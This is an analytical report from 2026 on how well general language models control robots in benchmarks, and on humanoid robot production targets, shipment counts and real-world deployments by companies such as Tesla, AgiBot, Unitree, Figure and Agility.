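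*Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the RoboCurve trials, in which Astra controlled real arms at a table by giving exact gripper positions. It put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a puzzle piece in only 2 of 20. With so few attempts, the underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 99% for the block and from 3% to 30% for the puzzle piece. These ranges are far apart, so the difference between the two tasks is real. *GPT-6 Astra Robots* (Blanco, 2026) puts Astra's cost at $0.94 a run, compared with $2.12 for Claude Fable 5.1, which also failed at fine work.

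*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared three ways of using Astra on one real two-armed robot at Toloka, a company that sells datasets. In the first, Astra wrote the code for a classical robotics program, which found objects with a separate vision model, built a 3D scene and planned the movements. One engineer finished this in a couple of evenings, where several engineers would once have needed months. The program succeeded in 60% of 20 scenes with one object and one container, and in 30% of 20 harder scenes, where the robot had to pick the right one of three objects and put it in the right one of two containers.

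When Astra looked at the camera images and directed the movements itself, success on the harder scenes rose to 90%. The program had usually identified the right object but failed on unusual shapes it had no rule for, such as clamps. Astra was responsible for both results, so the improvement probably came from Astra looking and adjusting as it went, not from knowing more about objects. In the third arrangement, Astra chose ready-made movements from text descriptions and succeeded in only 25% of the easy scenes.

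Toropov's result is some evidence against Goldberg's plan to rely on conventional engineering until robots have collected more data. The evidence is weak because a professional team would have spent more than two evenings on the program and all the tasks were simple picking and placing.

XDOF, a robot infrastructure company, has run a larger and more varied test called Ember-0. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a model controls a real two-armed robot on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. The tasks include pulling a towel to bring a soft toy within reach and tilting a tray so that a ball rolls into a bowl. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2%.

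With 480 attempts per model, chance can't explain a difference that large. GPT-6.2 Astra also tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no earlier model had managed. Earlier models had failed at the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts. Ropes and shirts bend, and their shapes are hard to describe with a few coordinates, so these successes weaken the view that language models can handle only rigid objects. Still, nearly three in five attempts failed.

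### How much depends on the harness

Wang and colleagues suspected that some of Astra's early failures came from the software around it. They kept the model and the motion planner fixed and changed the rest of that software one step at a time, scoring each version on 111 attempts that covered all 42 RoboDojo tasks. Each row below includes the changes from the rows above it. The costs are lower bounds.

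| Change to the harness | Score out of 100 | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Official version | 29.7 | – |
| Keep every image from the attempt | 34.7 | $3.76 |
| Stop each movement after 0.8 seconds to look again | 38.0 | $4.94 |
| Report the robot's own grip readings | 39.8 | $5.51 |
| Add depth estimated from the images | 42.4 | $7.74 |
| Let the model calculate 3D positions in code, with no limit on decisions | 50.3 | $12.53 |

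The share of attempts that fully succeeded rose from about 23% to 43% without any change to the model. Before the changes, the planning software sometimes produced a wild swing across the table, and Astra saw nothing until the movement ended. Depth estimates reduced the number of empty grasps from 41 to 16 over 42 attempts, even though they were off by tens of centimetres. They may still have shown correctly which of two objects was closer.

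Increasing Astra's reasoning effort helped less. The score rose from 33.3 at low effort to 38.0 at medium, but was 37.4 at high. This matches the spatial benchmarks, where the strongest models often reasoned well once they had accurate measurements.

Huang and colleagues saw similar effects when they removed parts of a different harness. According to 机器之心's *对决RoboColiseum！GPT、Claude、Gemini机器人能力PK，险胜之后还有黑马* (2026), removing reports of how far each movement had missed its target lowered success on ten tasks from 90% to 80%. That is a difference of one task, but the average number of decisions also rose from 16.7 to 35.6. Without a record of its earlier moves, Astra picked up a block and then kept repeating nearly the same failed placement. It finished two of four layouts instead of all four.

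The process was also slow in these tests. With the full harness, the block task took an average of 65 minutes and 27.5 decisions, or more than two minutes per decision.

### A simulated humanoid

Artificial Analysis began with AA-Robotics v0.1, an October 2026 preview in which models controlled real robot arms in the company's laboratory. On 25 November it released the successor, AA-Robotics-Sim, which is the humanoid test that included the dishwasher. The test covers ten household and light industrial tasks, with ten scored attempts at each, and gives partial credit for unfinished work.

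| Model | Score out of 100 | Full successes in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time on four tasks, which account for 40 of its 61 successes: playing the toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart that arrives by conveyor, and navigation. Every other model also completed navigation every time. No model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. On the other five tasks, which included pouring water and putting a box on a shelf, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 21 of 50 attempts.

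The rules suit models that program well, because a model keeps only notes and code from practice. The keys of a toy piano stay in the same places relative to one another, so a program that finds them once can find them again, whereas a heap of clothes on a chair has a new shape each time. The perfect record on the conveyor task is harder to dismiss, because the part has to be fully seated, much as RoboCurve's puzzle piece does. But the part is simulated, and physics engines can make tight fits easier than they are in reality.

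### RoboColiseum and the Robot Intelligence Index

Two rankings published a month apart seem to conflict on whether general models have overtaken specialised ones. In October 2026, Huang and colleagues connected four general models to RoboColiseum, a simulated benchmark with 78 tasks in four groups. The table compares the best two with the leading specialised policies.

| Model | Following instructions | Spatial reasoning | General manipulation | Robustness | Overall |
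|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paimon (specialised) | 89.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 86.5 | 77.5 |
| HiDream-O1-Embodied (specialised) | 89.1 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 79.8 | 76.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.6 | 82.5 | 46.7 | 79.3 | 76.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.4 | 78.3 | 45.9 | 80.4 | 76.0 |

The overall scores are nearly equal, but they make the general models look better than they are. The robustness tasks repeat the instruction tasks with changes such as worse images or a moved camera, so half of the overall score depends on following instructions. On general manipulation, all four general models scored lower than every specialised policy that Huang and colleagues listed.

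Astra scored 86 out of 100 at opening doors but 7 at clearing a desk. All four general models scored zero at stacking bowls, mainly because they used up their allotted moves on failed attempts to grasp the rim. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the manipulation failures to a poor understanding of how to grasp objects. In a separate trial, Astra approached a pot awkwardly at first, but took it by the handles with both hands after the researchers gave it explicit advice on grasping.

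Performance also depended on image quality. When the testers dropped frames, blocked lenses and added noise, scores on the instruction tasks fell by about 20 points for Claude Opus 5.5, by 32 points for Astra, and from 95.5 to about 18 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

The specialised policies may have had an advantage because they kept their own training, while the general models received no task-specific help. The results also depend on the simulator's accuracy. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, which reads like an advertisement for the platform, reports an 89.5% correlation between simulated and real-robot results. Even if that figure is right, it mostly shows that the simulator ranks models correctly. The simulator could still make particular grasps too easy or too hard.

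In November, Playground's Robot Intelligence Index ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first and Claude Fable 5.2 second, ahead of every dedicated robot model. The index works like a chess rating. If systems A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the odds that A outscores B on the same benchmark are

odds = 10^((R_A − R_B) / 400)

GPT-6.2 Astra's rating of 2,051 is about 800 points above that of π0, the best policy in the index in October 2024. An 800-point lead gives odds of 100 to 1. The best rating rose by a little over 380 points in three months, which multiplies the odds by nine. Playground's claim of a ninefold gain in relative capability comes from this increase.

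The odds describe how reliably one system beats another, and they can be very high even when the margin is small. A policy that completed 12% of the tasks on every benchmark would always outscore one that completed 10%, but the difference would matter little to a customer. π0 is also a weak baseline by current standards. On NVIDIA's RoboLab leaderboard, it succeeded in 27 of 420 attempts in one part of the benchmark and 1 of 220 in another.

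GPT-6.2 Astra scored 317 points higher on the index than GPT-6 Astra, which means its odds of outscoring a fixed opponent were about six times as high. On XDOF's real robots, its success rate was about twice GPT-6 Astra's.

Much of the disagreement between the two rankings comes from when each took place.

| | RoboColiseum, October 2026 | Robot Intelligence Index, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best general models | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 |
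| Tasks | Simulated, with manipulation as one group of four | Several benchmarks, including some on real robots |
| Limit on an attempt | A budget of robot actions | Each benchmark's own limit |
| What the score means | Average progress through the steps of a task | Odds of outscoring a rival |

Huang and colleagues' comparison included neither of the two models at the top of Playground's list. In the index, the leading system's odds of beating π0 stayed near 20 to 1 until November. Then, within eight days, Claude Fable 5.2 raised them to 50 to 1 and GPT-6.2 Astra raised them to 104 to 1. Those two releases account for about three-quarters of the three-month rise in rating points.

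Even for a single version of a model, results depend on the tasks and the harness. On RoboDojo's precision tasks, Wang and colleagues' first two harness changes brought GPT-6 Astra's score close to that of DM0.5, then the leaderboard's strongest VLA. On RoboColiseum's manipulation tasks, however, DM0.5 scored 63.7 and GPT-6 Astra 45.9. Specialised policies were probably still clearly ahead on much physical work in October, and the newest general models have probably closed at least some of that gap. Running GPT-6.2 Astra on RoboColiseum would show how much of the gap has closed.

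Playground's absolute figures are more modest than its odds. The company measures the share of tasks on which the best policy succeeds at least 80% of the time. Across five benchmarks it has followed since January 2025, that share rose from 25% in August 2026 to 43% in November. This was much faster than in the previous year, when the share rose by only eight points. But the best language model still finishes only one in ten of the hardest tasks in RoboDojo's real-robot version.

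### The dispute over Astra's robot skills

Those who think general scaling is overtaking robot-specific training can point out that robotics companies spent years collecting demonstrations, and then a model that OpenAI sells mainly for work on computers passed their best systems within about ten weeks. Wang and colleagues describe models like GPT-6 Astra as controlling robots without any robot-specific training. Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, told Williams that the model had "kind of shocked people", but also called it "not very useful" at present.

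Playground suspects that the November gains came instead from AI companies fine-tuning their general models for robots. Language models control robots largely by writing code, so Playground compared 21 models' robot ratings with their scores on 13 coding benchmarks. Models that score higher on coding usually have higher robot ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. But the newest leaders' robot ratings are higher than their coding scores predict, by 382 points for GPT-6.2 Astra and 190 for Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra's predicted rating is about level with the rating of August's best system.

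From Google's Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, the average coding percentile rose from 64 to 84, but the robot rating rose by only 70 points. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the coding percentile rose less, from 79 to 86, but the robot rating rose by 317 points. Accounting for general intelligence scores as well as coding hardly changed the result.

OpenAI also has a motive to train its models on robot data. Huxiu reports that the company once closed its robotics team because the data was too expensive, and that it now plans to build humanoids.

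None of this proves that OpenAI used robot data. Better vision, or practice at computer-aided design, could also raise a model's robot rating without raising its coding scores, and Playground acknowledges that public results can't identify the cause. The cause matters for the forecasts because, if robot data produced the November jump, the jump supports only the weak version of general scaling, in which one model learns everything because its makers add whatever data it needs. GPT-6 Astra's September results are better evidence for the strong version, in which physical skill comes without such data, but they were much less impressive.

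Zeyu Shen, the Princeton doctoral student who doubts that Astra will take over robotics, also told Williams that it reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is far too large to run on board a robot. A robot would need a small local model anyway, in case its internet connection failed. The largest version of RT-2 had similar problems in 2023, when it needed four AI chips outside the robot and produced only one to three commands a second. Astra is much slower, with pauses of several seconds.

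The cost partly reflects how often the models fail. According to Playground, completing one of RoboDojo's hardest tasks takes about $115 and 30 minutes. Only one attempt in ten succeeds, so each attempt costs about $11.50 and takes three minutes. Better software could also reduce the cost of each attempt. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) reports Astra robot agents that used 65% fewer tokens and had a 14% higher success rate.

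The evidence on tasks involving physical contact is changing fastest. In October, Astra could set the angles of all 20 joints in each of two robot hands but never gripped a bowl stably, according to 机器之心. It also picked up a phone but couldn't connect its charger, and 新智元 reports that it failed to plug in a network cable. By late November, GPT-6.2 Astra had tied a knot and seated every part on the simulated conveyor, and the leading model's odds on precision tasks had risen 21-fold. Sceptics who cite only the puzzle piece are therefore relying on an outdated model, but nobody has yet shown a general model doing this kind of work both quickly and reliably.

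Some researchers combine the two kinds of model. In one system that Huang and colleagues describe, the VLA π0.5 proposes movements, and Astra reviews and corrects them. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) lists this among several recent designs and argues that studies tied to one benchmark give only a partial picture of what Astra can do. This division would answer part of Shen's objection, since the smaller model could keep the robot moving while the larger one is still computing. Robot data would also remain valuable, because the smaller model would still need it to learn movements.

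## Humanoid production targets for 2024 to 2026 and what was built

Humanoid robots could collect much of that data if companies built enough of them. Several makers set production targets for 2024 to 2026, which are easier to check than most forecasts in the debate. American companies mostly fell far short, while several Chinese companies met their targets.

The targets in the table are for robots built, robots delivered or factory capacity. Capacity is the weakest kind of target, because a line that could make 12,000 robots a year may make only a few hundred. The independent counts come from the market research firms Omdia and Smart Analytics Global. "Company" means the maker itself reported the outcome, and a dash means there is no reliable figure.

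| Company | Forecast made | Target | Outcome | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | April 2024 | Sales to outside customers by the end of 2025 | None by early December 2026 | Company |
| Tesla | January 2025 | About 10,000 built in 2025 | Hundreds | Press |
| Tesla | March 2025 | About 5,000 built in 2025 | Hundreds | Press |
| Tesla | March 2025 | About 50,000 built in 2026 | Probably under 20,000 | Estimate, explained below |
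| Tesla | January 2026 | First production line starts by the end of 2026 | Started by October | Company |
| Figure | March 2025 | Capacity for up to 12,000 a year | About 150 shipped in 2025 | Omdia |
| 1X | March 2025 | Robots in a few hundred to a few thousand homes by the end of 2025 | First customer deliveries moved to 2026 | Company |
| Agility | September 2023 | Hundreds built in a new factory's first year, later up to 10,000 a year | About 150 shipped in 2025 | Omdia |
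| Apptronik | 2025 | Commercial launch in 2026, with no number of robots | – | – |
| Unitree | February 2026 | 10,000 to 20,000 shipped in 2026 | About 5,900 in the first half | Smart Analytics Global |
| AgiBot | 2025 | Up to 5,000 in 2025 | About 5,200 shipped | Omdia |
| UBTech | 2025 | 500 to 1,000 in 2025 | About 1,000 shipped | Omdia |
| XPeng | November 2025 | Mass production by the end of 2026 | Started, output unknown | Company |

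### Tesla's targets for Optimus

On Tesla's January 2025 earnings call, chief executive Elon Musk said the internal plan was to build roughly 10,000 Optimus humanoids that year (transcribed in Fortune, 2025). He added that Tesla would probably miss that number but would make several thousand. At a company meeting in March, he set a goal of 5,000 for 2025 and about 50,000 for 2026. Because Musk doubted the 10,000 figure when he gave it, 5,000 is the fairer target to compare with Tesla's 2025 output.

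Tesla built at most a fifth of the 5,000 Optimus robots it had targeted for 2025. Press reports put its output that year in the hundreds, and Omdia counted about 150 as shipped. In October 2025, the brokerage service LongPort relayed a report that Tesla had abandoned the target because of problems with the hand's design.

Musk had a financial reason to be optimistic. He told investors on the January call that Optimus could eventually bring in more than $10 trillion in revenue. But his later forecasts of when production would start were much more accurate. By October 2025 he was promising a first production line before the end of 2026, and Tesla repeated this date in its January 2026 results (techyes, *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings*). By the April 2026 earnings call, Tesla planned to start production that summer in Fremont, California, in the space where it had made the Model S and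 Model X (Alvarez, 2026, *FULL TRANSCRIPT*).

In July, Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) still listed the Fremont line as under construction, with production to start "soon". *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) summarises a September report by The Information, a technology news site, that Tesla went from a few dozen robots a week in small-batch testing in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August. Managers wanted more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year and about 20,000 a week eventually.

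Tesla's latest earnings report, from 21 October, confirms that production has started but does not give the rate. EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026) notes that the company described Fremont only as an "Early Ramp". According to 易's *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (2026), Tesla disclosed no output, orders or sales revenue for the robot and left its capacity blank. The figure of several hundred a week is therefore plausible but unconfirmed.

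Tesla's target of 50,000 robots for 2026 is out of reach even on generous assumptions. If Tesla made 500 a week at the start of August and raised the rate steadily to 1,000 by the end of December, it would build about 16,500 in those 22 weeks, or about a third of the target. The few dozen a week it made earlier in the year would add little.

The goal of 20,000 a week, or about a million a year, is much further away. Musk said on the October call that reaching it would take at least a year (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). To get there from 300 a week in exactly a year, Tesla would have to double its output about six times, or once every two months. The reported tenfold rise by August was faster, but a factory that starts with a few dozen robots a week can grow tenfold without straining many of its suppliers.

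In April 2024, Musk guessed that Tesla might sell Optimus to outside customers by the end of 2025, 20 months away. In October 2026, he expected the first deliveries around the end of 2027, 14 months away. The forecast wait had shortened by only six months in two and a half years. If it kept shrinking at that rate, customers would wait almost six more years.

That extrapolation is probably too pessimistic, because Tesla now has a production line, which it lacked in 2024. Its target date also held steady through the autumn. At the shareholder meeting on 3 December, Musk again expected Tesla to be making a useful Optimus at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). He had warned investors in October not to expect large sales that year.

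### The Chinese makers

AgiBot, a Shanghai company, shipped about 5,200 robots in 2025, slightly more than Musk had wanted Tesla to build. It shipped about 8,400 in the first half of 2026, or 44% of the world total, according to figures in TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). UBTech, which makes full-size humanoids for factories, reached the top of its target range for 2025. Unitree shipped 5,900 robots in the first half of 2026. At that pace it would ship 11,800 over the year, near the bottom of its target range of 10,000 to 20,000.

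The Chinese targets were easier in some ways. The top of Unitree's and UBTech's target ranges was double the bottom, and none of these companies promised to multiply output tenfold in a year, as Musk did for 2026. Many of Unitree's robots are also child-sized, and about 1,400 of AgiBot's first 5,000 had wheels instead of legs, while Tesla was trying to build a full-size robot with a hand as capable as a person's.

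The makers also had different starting points. Unitree had sold four-legged robots for years and could reuse much of what it knew about making motors and legs. Musk told investors on a July 2026 call (transcribed by AllMind, 2026) that Optimus had no existing supply chain because everything on it was new, and that the early part of the production curve would be "quite flat and long". This was a better forecast than the one for 5,000 robots 16 months earlier.

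Chinese makers could also sell robots that were not yet very capable, because many of their customers wanted them for research, display or entertainment. Tesla chose to wait until Optimus could do industrial work, which partly explains its low sales. That choice does not excuse the missed production targets, because Tesla had planned to use the first robots itself.

### Why the counts differ

Omdia put worldwide humanoid shipments at about 13,000 in 2025. All the counts for 2026 show very fast growth, but their totals differ. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares three of them for the first half of the year, and IDC, another market research firm, published a fourth in September.

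| Who counted | Period | Robots shipped | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | First half of 2026 | 19,100 | 275% |
| Counterpoint Research | First half of 2026 | Over 22,000 | Close to 300% |
| IDC | First half of 2026 | Nearly 25,000 | 432% |
| China's Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | First half of 2026 | Over 30,000, from Chinese makers alone | – |
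| Counterpoint Research | First nine months of 2026 | Over 38,000 | – |

The alliance's figure for China is more than 50% higher than Smart Analytics Global's figure for the whole world. One likely reason is that they define "humanoid" differently. Excluding wheeled models would cut the count of AgiBot's first 5,000 robots by more than a quarter, and also excluding child-sized robots would greatly reduce Unitree's total.

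Differences in definition can't easily explain why IDC had the lowest count of the three firms in 2025 and the highest in 2026. The growth rates imply that in the first half of 2025 IDC counted roughly 4,700 robots, Smart Analytics Global 5,100 and Counterpoint 5,500. A broader definition would normally have raised IDC's count in both years, unless the extra types of robot it included were almost absent in 2025. IDC may instead have found more makers, or received more generous figures from them.

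Firms may also count robots at different points, such as when they leave the production line, go to a distributor or reach a customer. These can fall in three different months, and some robots never leave their maker. Unitree said it built more than 6,500 humanoids in 2025 and shipped more than 5,500, while Omdia credited it with 4,200. If Tesla did build several hundred robots a week in August and September, it would rank among the world's largest producers for those months, but a shipment count could leave out almost all of those robots because they stayed inside the company.

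China's share of the market also depends on what is counted. Two articles based on IDC's figures for the same six months give it as 95% and 77.9%. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) probably counts robots made by Chinese companies. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) probably counts robots delivered in China, since 77.9% of the nearly 25,000 shipped worldwide is the roughly 19,000 it reports for the country. If so, Chinese companies exported about 4,000 robots in that period. Smart Analytics Global's figure of over 97% is also a share by manufacturer.

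The safest comparisons use one firm's counts over time. Counterpoint's counts, the most recent, show shipments rising from an average of about 11,000 a quarter in the first half of 2026 to over 16,000 in the third quarter. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports that shops, theme parks and other public places accounted for most of the growth.

### Forecasts for 2026

Forecasts for worldwide humanoid shipments in 2026 ranged from about 50,000 to over 100,000. Counterpoint counted 38,000 in the first nine months, so the lower end looks nearly certain and the upper end nearly impossible. The table shows the fourth-quarter shipments needed to reach each total.

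| Forecast for 2026 | Needed in the fourth quarter | Compared with the third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 12,000 | 25% lower |
| 60,000 | 22,000 | 38% higher |
| 100,000 | 62,000 | Almost four times as high |

The middle row is the projection that TechNode reported in August alongside the count of 19,100. The third quarter exceeded the average of the first two by about 45%. Meeting the projection would take slightly slower growth than that, so it may or may not be met.

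Even a higher count would not make the highest forecasts likely. The alliance's first-half total was 36% above Counterpoint's, even though it left out foreign makers. If the same gap held for the first nine months, the total would be about 52,000. To reach 100,000 for the year, makers would still need 48,000 in the fourth quarter, more than twice the third-quarter figure with the same 36% adjustment.

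Forecasts for the whole industry have been more accurate than Musk's for Tesla, partly because AgiBot's success can offset Tesla's delays in an industry total. The industry forecasts were also easier to meet because they count every shipped robot equally, whether it works in a factory or is displayed in a shop window.

### What caused the misses

Parts supply explains much of Tesla's slow start. If s_i is the number of good copies of part i that arrive each week, and each robot needs n_i of them, the factory's weekly output can't exceed

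output = the smallest value of s_i / n_i

A factory that receives 600 good hands a week can build at most 300 two-handed robots a week, even if every other supplier could support 20,000. Optimus has about 10,000 parts. If each independently had a 99.99% chance of arriving on time, the chance of all of them arriving on time would be only 37%. Lambert's September article describes suppliers that couldn't maintain quality at volume and parts that didn't line up during assembly.

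The hand was the worst of these parts, and its design was also a problem. In October 2026, a Tesla engineer called it one of the hardest pieces of hardware and said its custom gears still raised reliability concerns. Musk said the fingers must be soft enough to handle delicate objects but able to survive constant wear. A late redesign makes the supply problem worse because suppliers must retool and start improving quality again. The robots Tesla was building in September were not the version it planned to sell, which has to pass stricter durability tests.

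None of these problems was a failure of spatial or physical reasoning, since even a model that reasoned perfectly would not have given Tesla better gears. The missed targets support forecasters who expect hardware to determine the pace of progress, and Musk himself lists the hand and the robot's working life among the obstacles. They are weaker evidence about hardware in general, because AgiBot and Unitree showed that a company can build thousands of humanoids if their hands don't have to do as much.

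Lack of skill limits deliveries more than production. Musk also listed AI among the problems to solve before outside customers receive Optimus, and said that Tesla was still working on its architecture. According to Lambert, the robots already in Tesla's factories do specific programmed tasks in supervised areas. This suggests that Optimus can't easily learn new jobs, because Tesla has its own factories, engineers and robots, and would be unusually willing to use Optimus for those jobs if it could.

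Shipment counts alone can't separate weak demand for humanoids from the robots' lack of skill. Tesla has published no order numbers, and the growth in Chinese shipments shows that many customers will buy some kind of humanoid. But if a factory owner declines to buy one because it can do only a single task, the lost sale looks like weak demand, although the underlying problem is the robot's control policy. Agility's and Figure's low shipments could have the same cause, or they could reflect price, safety rules or production problems.

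Tesla named hands, durability and AI together, so its delays can't show which one is the main obstacle. AI would become the better explanation if Tesla solved the hand and still delivered nothing. Durability would be the better explanation if Tesla delivered robots that learned new tasks but wore out in a month. Chinese makers increased shipments several-fold while robots still had trouble with everyday objects, so higher volumes don't show that reasoning has improved.

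Robot production could still affect AI reasoning later by supplying data. Tesla has no fleet of robots collecting experience as its cars do, so it plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks in its Optimus Academy. If 10,000 robots practised for 16 hours a day, they would record 160,000 hours daily. In just over three days, they would pass the half a million hours that Generalist AI had collected by April 2026. Much of that practice would be repetitive, and a robot with a broken hand records little useful data. But Tesla's missed production targets also delayed a large experiment that could have tested whether progress is limited by a lack of robot data, as some people think.

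## What the delivered humanoids did

Most humanoids delivered in 2025 and 2026 went to buyers who didn't need them to handle unfamiliar objects. The deliveries show that manufacturers can build humanoids, but evidence about the robots' physical reasoning has to come from the work they do.

Gasgoo reports Counterpoint's breakdown of the roughly 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026. The last column multiplies each share by that total.

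| Use | Share | Robots, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment and performance | 33.6% | 7,400 |
| Research and data production | 27% | 5,900 |
| Service and guidance | about 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% | 2,800 |
| Warehousing and logistics | 4.9% | 1,100 |
| Everything else, including homes | about 3% | 600 |

Dancing takes excellent balance, but a robot can repeat the same routine on an empty stage without judging what anything weighs or where it will fit. Tang Wenbin, who runs the Chinese robotics company Yuanli Lingji, described much of what the industry shows as "dancing disguised as working", according to *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job*, a Reuters investigation from August 2026 reprinted by SigmaLive.

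An even smaller share of Unitree's 2025 humanoid sales went to industry. According to its prospectus, as summarised in Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026), 70% to 74% of its humanoids went to universities and research institutes and only about 9% went to industrial use.

Even the manufacturing share probably overstates how many robots do work that a person would otherwise be paid to do. Chinese governments spent at least $230 million on humanoids and related items in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier. An analyst at Interact Analysis told The Irish Times that most Chinese deployments were in government-sponsored research centres, which provide little evidence about commercial use (*Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer*, 2026). In a Gartner survey, 1.64% of customers had deployed a humanoid,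 and the rest were still exploring the idea (cited in DoNews, *人形机器人企业高喊的量产目标，或许是个伪命题*, 2026).

### BMW, GXO, Toyota and Tesla

Figure's work at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, is among the best-documented factory jobs. Humanoid Guide's *Humanoid deployments in 2026 favor Figure and Agility* relays the company's account of an 11-month pilot that ended in 2025. The Figure 02 robot placed sheet-metal parts into welding fixtures to within five millimetres. It ran for more than 1,250 hours, loaded more than 90,000 parts and contributed to more than 30,000 cars.

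Figure says the robot worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. Eleven months of those shifts would total about 2,400 hours, but the robot logged only about half that. It also averaged one car every 150 seconds, although its reported cycle time was 84 seconds. Some of the difference may be due to waiting for the production line rather than the robot's performance.

Figure reports that more than 99% of placements in each shift were accurate. At the average pace, a ten-hour shift involved about 720 parts, so up to seven could have been placed inaccurately. The reported totals do not include how often employees stepped in, which would be the best measure of the robot's independence. Similar parts went into the same fixtures every day, so the job needed little adaptation. The deployment is good evidence of endurance and repeatable placement, but weak evidence that the robot could do a more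 varied task such as loading a dishwasher.

BMW remained interested in humanoids after the pilot ended. Figure retired Figure 02 and gave its successor, Figure 03, a different job at the same plant, putting parts in the order the line needs them. BMW also planned to bring humanoids to its Leipzig plant from summer 2026.

Agility has the broader record. The company says Digit has worked more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites, or about 33 years of full-time human work. In November 2025 it reported that Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes at a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO. It is hard to judge Digit's speed from that total without knowing how many hours the work took. The rate would be 100 totes an hour if it took 1,000 hours, but only 10 an hour if it took 10,000.

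Toyota's plant in Woodstock, Ontario, tried three Digit robots for a year and then contracted for four more, according to Live in the Future. The robots load totes onto automated tuggers. The order is small but carries some weight, because Toyota had time to judge the robots and evidently found them useful enough to pay for. Still, seven robots doing one job that tolerates mistakes is far from general factory labour.

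Tesla has reported less work by its humanoids. Elon Musk told investors in January 2026 that its factories were not yet using Optimus "in a material way" and that the robots were there mainly to learn. According to Humanoid Guide, the widely repeated claim that more than a thousand Optimus robots work on Tesla's production lines did not come from Tesla. The autumn reports of Optimus doing programmed tasks in supervised areas suggest some progress since January, but Tesla has not published the hours or output needed to measure it.

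### Why longer jobs go worse

Xiaomi's trials in its own car factory come closer to measuring what limits these robots. In March 2026, its humanoids fitted nuts on both sides of a workstation for three hours without help, succeeding 90.2% of the time and keeping up with a line that moved every 76 seconds. By July the success rate was 98%, compared with about 99% for people, according to 虎嗅's *造车的人，造手机的人，和造机器人的人* (2026). If each installation takes one 76-second cycle, the robot fails about eight times in an eight-hour shift and a person about four times. Gasgoo's *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars* (2026) reports a 90% success rate for Xiaomi's robots on another job, sorting console covers and folding bins.

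The head of Xiaomi's robot team also compared the robots' efficiency with people's on tasks of different lengths. The last column below shows how many hours a day a robot would have to work to do as much as a person does in an eight-hour shift.

| Length of task | Efficiency compared with a person | Hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 seconds | 70% to 80% | 10 to 11 |
| 30 to 60 seconds | 60% to 70% | 11 to 13 |
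| Over a minute | about 30% | 27 |

A robot that doesn't need sleep can make up for the first two rows. No day is long enough for the third.

The robot's efficiency dropped sharply on long tasks, which suggests causes besides slow motors, such as repeated attempts or pauses between steps. Slow motors alone would make the robot lose about the same share of its time on tasks of any length. The longer tasks may also have been harder in other ways. All of them took place at fixed stations with clear boundaries, so efficiency would probably be lower in an unfamiliar workplace.

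According to UBTech, its robots were about half as efficient as people in January 2026. Kelvin Lau, an analyst at Daiwa Capital Markets, told The Irish Times that 80% of human efficiency might be enough for factories because robots take no breaks or holidays. Some customers already seem satisfied, since 虎嗅 lists BYD and Airbus among the buyers that ordered again. UBTech sold 921 full-size industrial humanoids in the first half of 2026.

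Pharmacy work is a more varied test. The Chinese company Galbot has put robots in pharmacies in more than two dozen cities, where each robot typically has to pick from 5,000 to 6,000 products. The robots move on wheels, pick with a gripper and a suction cup, and take about a minute per product. Galbot reports a success rate above 95% and says most failures come from trouble grasping items, not from choosing the wrong ones. General models controlling robot arms had the same weakness in October 2026, following instructions very well but manipulating objects poorly.

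### Homes

A home is a much harder test, because people leave different objects in different places every day. 1X had hoped to reach at least a few hundred homes by the end of 2025, but moved its first customer deliveries to 2026. By July it had more than 10,000 pre-orders and a factory designed to make about 10,000 robots a year. Interesting Engineering found no independent confirmation of how many robots had reached customers.

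Deliveries alone would not show what the robots can do by themselves. When 1X opened orders in October 2025, it told buyers that its staff could control the robot remotely for chores it hadn't learned. Reliable figures for how much household work those operators do are hard to find. Interesting Engineering advises buyers to ask for the average time between unplanned interventions and the share of each shift that a robot completes without remote help, and both figures would also help in judging household robots.

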